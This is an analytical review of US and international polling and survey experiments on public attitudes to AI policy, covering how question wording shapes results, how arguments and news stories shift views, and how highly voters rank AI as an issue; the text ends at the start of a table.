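In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans which of two goals the government should prioritize in managing the growth of AI. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even at the cost of "limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was giving tech companies incentives to keep innovating so that America leads the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure. Trump voters also chose it, by 50% to 24%.

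The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, attacked the poll in *Polling as Propaganda*. It mainly objected that the question sets workers against tech companies, when technology that raises productivity tends to raise living standards in general. This is a fair criticism of the wording. Both options mention a drawback, as a trade-off question should, but the drawbacks are very unequal. Most respondents would lose nothing from limits on tech profits, while "eliminating jobs" might include their own. The worker option also includes health care, which is popular regardless of AI.

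ITIF goes too far, though, in concluding that we can't learn anything from the answers about what people want from AI policy. In the same article, ITIF itself calls for more help for displaced workers, which is half of the option that 58% chose. But the poll doesn't show how many people would still choose that help if it meant slower growth or higher taxes on themselves.

ITIF also objects that the poll primed respondents by presenting the economy as "already rigged for the elite". That phrase comes from Blue Rose's commentary on its results, not from the question about workers and tech companies. In a separate survey the previous December, Blue Rose asked whether things in America are "rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone", and 64% chose "rigged". That wording is loaded, but it can't have primed the people who answered in March unless they took both surveys.

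The objection that Blue Rose mixed up AI with the cost of living is stronger. The firm claims voters see the two as "one unified threat". It shows that many people struggle with prices and many worry about AI, but it published no question about whether people connect the two. Many people could have both worries without blaming AI for high prices.

Blue Rose found that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic, and that 69% thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results appear on the same slide, and neither is in the opening summary, yet ITIF accuses the firm of burying the first, its most balanced result, and leading with the second.

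That slide, which draws on a January survey of 8,559 people, also has a much gloomier result that ITIF does not mention. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. These answers add up to 86%, so the firm probably left a middle option off the slide. Naming society and offering more ways to avoid taking sides seems to have reduced optimism far more than pessimism. So ITIF also chose the result that suited it, and the even split it calls "actual public sentiment" is no better a measure of public opinion than the two-to-one pessimism on the same slide.

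Blue Rose's last slide describes experiments that tested which of more than a thousand videos increase support for Democrats. The sample script claims that experts project AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF is right that mainstream economic research does not support this and that the slide reveals a partisan purpose. The experiments were separate, so they didn't affect the answers to the other questions, but they are a good reason to read Blue Rose's wording closely and to be wary of its commentary.

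### Should states be free to regulate AI?

Preemption here means a federal rule that overrides or blocks state AI laws. In November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption for a second time, two polls found large majorities that seemed to be on opposite sides.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 71% of voters preferred "a single national development policy" on AI to "50 individual states mandating their own". TechNet represents technology companies, which mostly want one set of federal rules. The Institute for Family Studies (2025), which had publicly warned against overriding state AI laws, ran a poll with YouGov in the same month. It asked voters whether they supported using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Voters opposed this by 57% to 19%, with 24% unsure.

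TechNet's question makes state regulation sound chaotic and doesn't mention that a national policy might cancel laws already in force. The Institute for Family Studies' question doesn't mention national rules, so respondents may have imagined that nobody would regulate AI. Its mention of attaching the measure to a military spending bill also makes the measure sound underhanded, though Congress was considering doing that. TechNet offered no "don't know" option for its main question, even though up to 22% chose that answer elsewhere in the survey.

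Many people probably agree with both positions. If 71% want a single national policy and 57% don't want Congress to block the states, at least 28% must hold both views. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's own survey, 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". A question that makes people choose between the two levels of government can't show how many want both.

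In TechNet's survey, a long series of arguments added little support to a question that was already worded favourably. After the main question, respondents read about a dozen items, nearly all in favour of national rules. These covered "fragmented" state laws, competition from China and burdens on startups, with one sentence giving the case for the states. When respondents chose again, 75% supported a national policy, only 4 points more than before. Items before the main question had already raised the threat from China and the value of "clear rules", so the first result was not a clean baseline.

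TechNet put the 75% figure at the top of its findings. It also reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. But those voters had agreed with a statement about "national security standards", which few people would expect a city or state to set.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also used slanted statements. In May 2025, it found that 59% of voters opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But 81% agreed with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and said "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 22-point difference probably comes from the emotive wording and some people's habit of agreeing with statements.

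*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which tried to use neutral wording. In the survey, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. That doesn't prove the wording was neutral, because people who dislike AI might see a neutral question as biased. But the result is close to those of the group's earlier polls, so the majority against blocking states probably doesn't depend on the mention of a military bill.

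The three surveys by opponents of preemption used different pollsters or questions, and all found majorities of around 60%. Together they are better evidence than any one of them alone, though the evidence would be stronger if a neutral sponsor had run one. Another opponent, the Tech Oversight Project, polled likely voters in one California and one Massachusetts congressional district in May 2026. Its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in Republican Jay Obernolte's California district opposed "efforts to weaken" protection against catastrophic risks. "Weaken" is the campaigners' word, and a supporter would probably call the same policy a national standard.

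In California, too, support for state or federal AI policy depended on how pollsters worded the choice. Rosenblatt found in 2024 that 51% wanted AI policy set "at a federal level" and 25% "at a state level". A month later, the AI Policy Institute and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. Rosenblatt's question didn't include that condition, so respondents were in effect choosing who would do the job best.

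### Banning automation, job by job

Americans who fear that AI will take jobs don't necessarily want to ban it from doing so. *Americans want artisanal code* reports a poll in which the magazine The Argument asked whether people would support a ban on using AI to replace human workers in each of several professions. Software engineering was the only profession where supporters outnumbered opponents, by 44% to 41%. Manufacturing was tied at 44% each, and for many other professions opponents led by more than 10 points.

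Even with 3,000 respondents, a 3-point lead would be within the margin of error, so it isn't certain that more Americans support a ban for software engineers than oppose one. The differences between professions are more informative, because the same people answered about each. The Argument had expected the most sympathy for teachers or truck drivers. It suggests that people were responding to news about AI writing code, and that they see programming as a route into the middle class. Neither explanation has been easy to test. Few people are likely to have considered such a ban before, so many answers were probably improvised.

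Adults under 30 were on average 9.5 points more likely to support a ban than people aged 45 to 64. The gap was 20 points for school teaching but almost disappeared for software engineering. A single question about protecting "jobs" would have hidden these differences, and it would probably have got more support, because people could have imagined whichever workers they most wanted to protect. The word "ban" also makes the remedy concrete. Blue Rose found 58% support for helping displaced workers, but far fewer people seem willing to stop employers from replacing them.

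### Giving respondents both sides first

Some researchers try to reduce the influence of wording by informing people before asking for their opinion. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels for about 20 minutes each. Respondents first read about AI's benefits and dangers, and then about a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before companies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, before giving their opinion of it.

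In the end, 79% were in favour, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 20% were against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. The most convincing opposing argument was that federal officials could use the tests to insert their own political bias into AI. Most respondents therefore backed testing while seeing some merit in the arguments against it. This makes the result harder to dismiss than one from a poll that mentions only the benefits of regulation, although respondents may have rated all the arguments more highly out of politeness.

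The 79% figure is still partly a product of the format, because the final question had no "don't know" option. Just before that question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable", and 70% scored it above 5. At least 9 of the 79 percentage points must therefore have come from people who found the proposal just tolerable at best.

The way a briefing is written can also affect people's answers. The researchers took some of the opposing arguments from the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, so opponents' real views were represented. But a supporting argument came first in every pair, and two of the supporting arguments described people whom AI had harmed, such as workers wrongly accused of benefit fraud. The opposing arguments were mostly about general principles, and vivid cases tend to be more persuasive. The survey had no randomly assigned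 group that answered without the briefing, so the results don't show how much the briefing changed opinions.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberated on proposals in Colorado's AI law. The organisers compared participants' views with those of control groups, which can show how deliberation changes opinions. But such events are expensive, and the people who take part may be more interested in politics than those who decline.

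### Varying the policy at random

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had one of two aims, "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" or "strengthening technological innovation in AI". Proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

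People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gaps between proposals from governments and from firms, and between international and national rules, were about a quarter as large. Because proposals varied on all three features at once, the preference for safety can't be due to people assuming that safety rules come from governments.

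The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If safety proposals won half the time in those pairs and 56% of the time overall, they must have won about 60% of the time against innovation proposals (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%).

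A direct question can make the preference look far more one-sided than the 60 to 40 split in the conjoint results. Common Sense Media found that 86% of American voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children and teenagers online, while 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because children are a more emotive subject than AI rules in general, and inattentive answers pull conjoint results towards an even split.

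Conjoint experiments do not remove the effect of wording. Lundgren and Tallberg labeled one policy aim "people's safety against AI harms", which is concrete and assumes the harms exist, and the other "technological innovation", which is abstract. To reduce this imbalance, they began each block with a description of both benefits and risks, but they did not test other labels. They also note that real laws have many more features than the three in their experiment.

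The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. The other preferences varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Americans favoured government rules over self-regulation but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

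## Do arguments and news stories change people's views of AI?

Reading a few paragraphs about AI can change people's beliefs about it within minutes, usually by a modest amount. Their views on specific policies change less. One team of researchers surveyed its respondents again about two months later and found no remaining effect.

Most of the evidence comes from information treatments, in which researchers show a text or video to a random part of a sample and then compare that group's answers with everyone else's. Many of these texts use framing, presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. Unlike in a split-ballot experiment, everyone answers the same question, but what they read or watch beforehand differs.

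### Arguments about jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised to promote AI and automation, predicting that they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. About 3,300 people read no statement, and the table shows how the other groups differed from them, in percentage points.

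| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when explaining why | Willing to sign a petition on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64%, among those who read no statement, to about 71%. The optimistic statement had a smaller effect, even though the share had more room to fall than to rise. Both effects are probably larger than a real speech would produce, because respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and few people read political news that carefully.

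The statements mostly affected people who had held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among people who had earlier written pessimistically about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. People who already agreed with a statement presumably learned little from it.

Choices between specific policies followed the arguments less closely. All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, and by similar amounts. Oddly, support for redistribution rose even among people who had just read that AI would create jobs. Perhaps reading anything about the subject led people to choose more policies. Support for two policies did depend on which statement people read. A tax on robots was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic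 one, and support for innovation tax credits rose by 3 to 4 points after the optimistic and balanced ones.

Earlier experiments on automation mostly told people only about its downsides. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people also hear about the benefits. In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a manufacturer introducing new technology. One group read a news story in which an employee predicted up to 150 job losses and lower wages for the remaining workers. Another group read that some jobs would be lost, others would be created and prices could fall. Everyone else saw four tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

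Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the company's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 after the story about costs, 3.68 after the vague description of costs and benefits, and 3.37 after the tables. People who got no figures probably imagined a better outcome than the tables showed, which was an average net loss of 33 jobs at the company. Price had the largest effect, with an average fairness rating of 3.52 when the product became 50% cheaper and 3.19 when its price stayed the same.

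Support for government policies did not differ between the groups. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including retraining, a basic income and an automation tax. Retraining was the most popular in every group. They note that most earlier experiments also found no average effect on policy preferences. But every group in their experiment read about some job losses, so the experiment can't show whether reading about job losses raises support for these policies. Tone may also explain part of the difference in fairness ratings, because the employee in the news story called the change "devastating" and the other texts were dry.

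In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some respondents news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected this to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the type of job described. On average, respondents' views changed only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction. Heinrich and Witko could not assign that knowledge at random, so the cause might be something that goes with it, such as education or careful reading.

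Showing people the threat from AI may change their views more than describing it. In a 2025 experiment cited by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Forecasts that AI would arrive sooner did little to change people's views. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Respondents read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports no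 meaningful change in their support for retraining or a basic income. Early dates also didn't change when respondents expected the job losses to come. Respondents either didn't believe the forecasts or didn't connect them with jobs.

### Why policy views move less than beliefs

A text can change people's beliefs about AI and still have no visible effect on their policy views, because that effect may be too small for a study to detect. If a text persuades ten people in every 100 that AI will destroy jobs, and three of those ten then decide to support retraining, support rises by 3 points. The margin of error when comparing two groups of 1,000 people is more than 4 points, so researchers would probably report no effect. Some of the null results on policy may well be small real effects.

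Someone newly convinced that AI will cut jobs can also have good reasons to keep the same policy views. They may doubt that a government training scheme would help, or may have supported one all along.

Making problems feel closer by similar amounts can change policy attitudes by very different amounts, as an experiment on topics other than AI found. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. The researchers tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on a cyberattack on satellites with 894. Compared with reading a ready-made story on the same issue, using the system made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and a shift of this size would move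 someone from the middle of the comparison group to roughly the 64th percentile.) Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a difference because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also changed the attitude questions between the two experiments, which makes the results harder to compare. If they are right about the effect of political division, people's views on AI policy will become harder to change as parties take sides.

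In Battiston and colleagues' results, any statement raised support for several policies, so an experiment is needed to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of mentioning AI. Bottan and Preuss registered one, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026, with a planned sample of 1,500. Some participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, others watch one about technology making workers more productive, and the rest watch one on an unrelated topic in economics. Independently of the video, a random half see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions. The plan also measures beliefs and policy preferences separately, though that alone can't show that a change in one caused a change in the other.

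### Articles about benefits and dangers

Longer, one-sided articles have had clearer effects. In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and the other described the harm it could do in those areas. Respondents then rated AI's likely impact on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with people who had read only a one-sentence definition of AI, the favourable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the critical one lowered it by 0.80. Support for further AI development rose by 0.24 points with the favourable article and fell by 0.67 with the critical one.

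The critical article increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the favourable one, which described what AI can do for medicine, did not reduce it.

These comparisons are flawed because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. The people who remained in the article groups may have been more patient than the comparison group, or different in other ways. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both faced the same rule. Their ratings of AI's impact differed by 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, which is a large difference for a few minutes' reading.

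### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

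Headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

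One result did suggest that the catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, which had more participants, people who saw the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference easily explained by chance.

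This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or deepfakes. But participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could express concern about one without lowering their rating of another. Ratings by the public also can't show whether extinction stories change how journalists, lawmakers and funders divide their limited time and money.

### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

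Critics also object to humanlike language about AI, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", because it may lead people to overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), using Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems like those on Netflix and Amazon. For each topic, half the readers got a humanlike version and half a plain one. For example, the humanlike version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

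Humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's views. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI and views on whether it would replace human workers. The evidence on the other measure was inconclusive. With 718 people in these groups, the study could have missed small effects, and humanlike language might still change views over years of exposure.

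To check that opinions could change in a single sitting at all, Hou and colleagues had a further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change on society was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. For safety testing, the factor was 37. Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence of a change is, not how big the change was.

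The Doomsday result is weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing, but people who have just read several pages about disaster can easily guess which answers the researchers expect. The packet had no clear effect on fear of losing control of AI, even though this is close to what such warnings are about.

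Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than how humanlike its language is. That is plausible and fits the experiment with mock news articles, but their evidence on content is weaker than their evidence on language. They tested language by random assignment, but tested content only by comparing people before and after.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey, without a control group, of people who attended an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the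 audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

Respondents twice estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one (40–60%) to the midpoint of the next (60–80%). Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

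If those 35 people had changed their answers at random, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would be very unlikely, so the study does show that answers in this group shifted towards higher risk over the evening. It can't show how much of the shift came from the arguments, because people who have just heard an author make a case may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

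It is also weak evidence about people who would not attend such a talk. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite.

Newcomers seem to have changed their views most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This could mean that arguments work best on people who have not heard them before, which would fit Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that their system affected people more if they were less familiar with the issue. But the groups are tiny, and the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the talk may have concluded that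 they had known less than they thought.

Kestin and Soares could have addressed several of these objections with a waiting list, by randomly inviting half of the people who registered and surveying the other half on the same evening for comparison. Social pressure would still have been a problem, but a second survey a month later would have reduced it.

### Testing campaign messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI that October. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those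 about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They say they plan to win support through everyday concerns and use it to get rules, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but the result supports the strategy the paper recommends.

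The scores only compare the messages with each other. Respondents had to pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so some message would rank first and another last whether all 18 moved people or none did. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure whether respondents did anything afterwards. People may also choose a message because they already agree with it, not because it persuaded them.

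Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, because people chose the other two messages as "most" and "least" about equally often. With a better-written message, extinction might also have scored higher, although it ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

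Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI, and their results don't fit this explanation especially well, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better. Their other suggestion, that people engage more with risks they can relate to their own lives, seems more likely.

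Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would mobilise many people. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In a larger study, Battiston and colleagues similarly found that a pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want government action, but not significantly more willing to sign a petition.

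People's stated willingness to act is a poor guide to whether they will. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, and at the end they got a link to it on Change.org. Only about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. A message test that measures only what people say they would do does not capture this drop.

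### Hearing both sides

Outside experiments, people seldom hear only one side for long. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which combined optimistic and pessimistic arguments, raised demand for intervention by 4 points. If the effects of the two sides had averaged out, the rise would have been about 2 points. This hints that bad news about AI affects opinion more than good news does. The mock article results also suggest this, since the critical article had at least twice the effect of the favourable one on most measures.

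The balanced statement also made people less willing to sign a petition. Most of the drop was in willingness to sign the optimistic petition, and people still willing to sign favoured the balanced one. The paper's title says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, which is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not clearly of the pessimistic one. A campaign that provokes a good reply may end up with supporters who agree with it but see less reason to act.

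In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a single politician presented the arguments for both sides. Voters more often hear the two sides from rival politicians, and may follow whichever politician they already trust. The effect of a debate would then depend on who takes which side, as well as on the arguments.

### How long do the effects last?

Most of these researchers measured opinions only in the same sitting, but Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again between December 2024 and January 2025. They found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy.

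With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 5 points. The survey would therefore probably have detected the pessimistic statement's original 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full, but could have missed an effect a third that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government fell, which gave people other things to think about. About 40% of respondents had also read at least one article or blog post on AI or automation, so the original statement was no longer the latest thing they had heard on the subject.

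Battiston and colleagues cite research suggesting that a text's effect wears off faster if it only brings a consideration to mind than if it teaches people something. A politician's three paragraphs of prediction probably reminded people of job losses more than it taught them anything. This also fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, which implies that people return to their old answer once job losses are no longer at the front of their minds.

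But reading something once is a poor model of seeing news every week. Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed high since. News coverage may not be the cause, but opinion on AI can evidently change for a long time. To find out whether repetition is the reason, researchers could send a random group of people stories about AI every week for several months, then survey them again six months after the stories stop.

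## How much does AI matter to voters?

AI ranks low among the issues American voters care about most, even for people who think it could end humanity. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

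The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because respondents could name only two issues and the 25% includes anyone who would have put AI third.

Still, if 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% did so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% did both. That means about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a top issue. About two thirds of those who named AI had not called extinction likely, so they presumably had jobs or other harms in mind.

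### Why fear doesn't become a priority

The simplest explanation for the small overlap is that many of the 27% don't firmly believe what they told the pollster. Someone who says "likely" on the spot and then forgets about it has no reason to rank AI above the price of food. But this can't explain everything, because about seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a much more ordinary belief, and AI still got only 6%.

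Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays "theoretical" for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. This is consistent with answers about timing. In 2023, far fewer Americans thought AI might well cause extinction within 10 years than within 50. According to The Argument, the two fields where voters did not oppose a ban on automation, software engineering and manufacturing, are also the most exposed to AI, though it is doubtful that factory work is among the most exposed.

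More immediate problems may also keep people from naming AI. In 2026 Americans were dealing with high prices and a war with Iran, and a person who can choose only two issues can easily choose those. This should matter much less when people rate each issue separately, because they can then call AI important without leaving out another issue. Even so, most people did not count AI among the most important issues for their vote in an October poll of this kind by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC. The share was 35% for AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

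AI may also rank low because people feel powerless. In December 2025, only 11% of Americans were very or extremely confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025). But this pessimism covers every problem, and people still put the economy and immigration at the top of the government's agenda. Powerlessness could explain AI's low rank only if people felt it more about AI than about other issues. There is some sign that they do, since about half of Americans trust neither party to handle AI. Voters who see no difference between the candidates on AI have little reason to vote on it, however worried they are.

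### How the format changes AI's rank

Open-ended questions are the hardest test of how much an issue matters to voters. Gallup's, the best known, asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters a similar question: which one issue they would most like to hear local candidates for Congress talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first with 29%, and fewer than 4% mentioned AI. In a spring survey by Napolitan News Service (2026), the top open-ended answers were the economy, Iran and politics in general, and AI was not among the top issues for either party's voters.

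AP-NORC lets people list up to five problems for the government to work on, which gives AI a better chance of being mentioned, but AI was not in the top ten in December 2025. Taxes came tenth with 13%, so at most 13% named AI. The result is a year old, and it may slightly understate concern about AI, because a coder could file an answer like "AI taking jobs" under unemployment. Mentions of unemployment and jobs rose from 11% to 14% in a year, but that change is within the margin of error.

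When pollsters supply a list of issues, AI's share depends partly on how many others are on it. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 shown in random order, then a second from the other 15. With two choices among 16 issues, the average issue gets 12.5%. The 6% that AI got in The Argument's poll would be about half the average on such a list.

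AI can rank lower when a poll lists more issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI came 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's ranking, though its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the past year. An issue can also move up a ranking because others fall. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of Americans who named abortion or women's rights in AP-NORC's open-ended question dropped from 16% to 4%, and the share who named the environment dropped from 21% to 12%.

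Another approach is to show people two issues at a time and ask which matters more. An issue's score is the share of its match-ups it wins. This picks up moderate concern that a "top two" question misses. If every voter considered AI the tenth most important of 39 issues, nobody would put it in their top two, but it would win 29 of its 38 match-ups, or 76%. Paired comparisons are therefore better for tracking an issue that many people care about somewhat, but worse for finding the few who might base their vote on it.

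Asking people to rate each issue separately produces the highest figures. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) covers the same October AP-NORC poll, in which about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, and 7 in 10 of ending the war with Iran.

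| What respondents did | Survey | Result for AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
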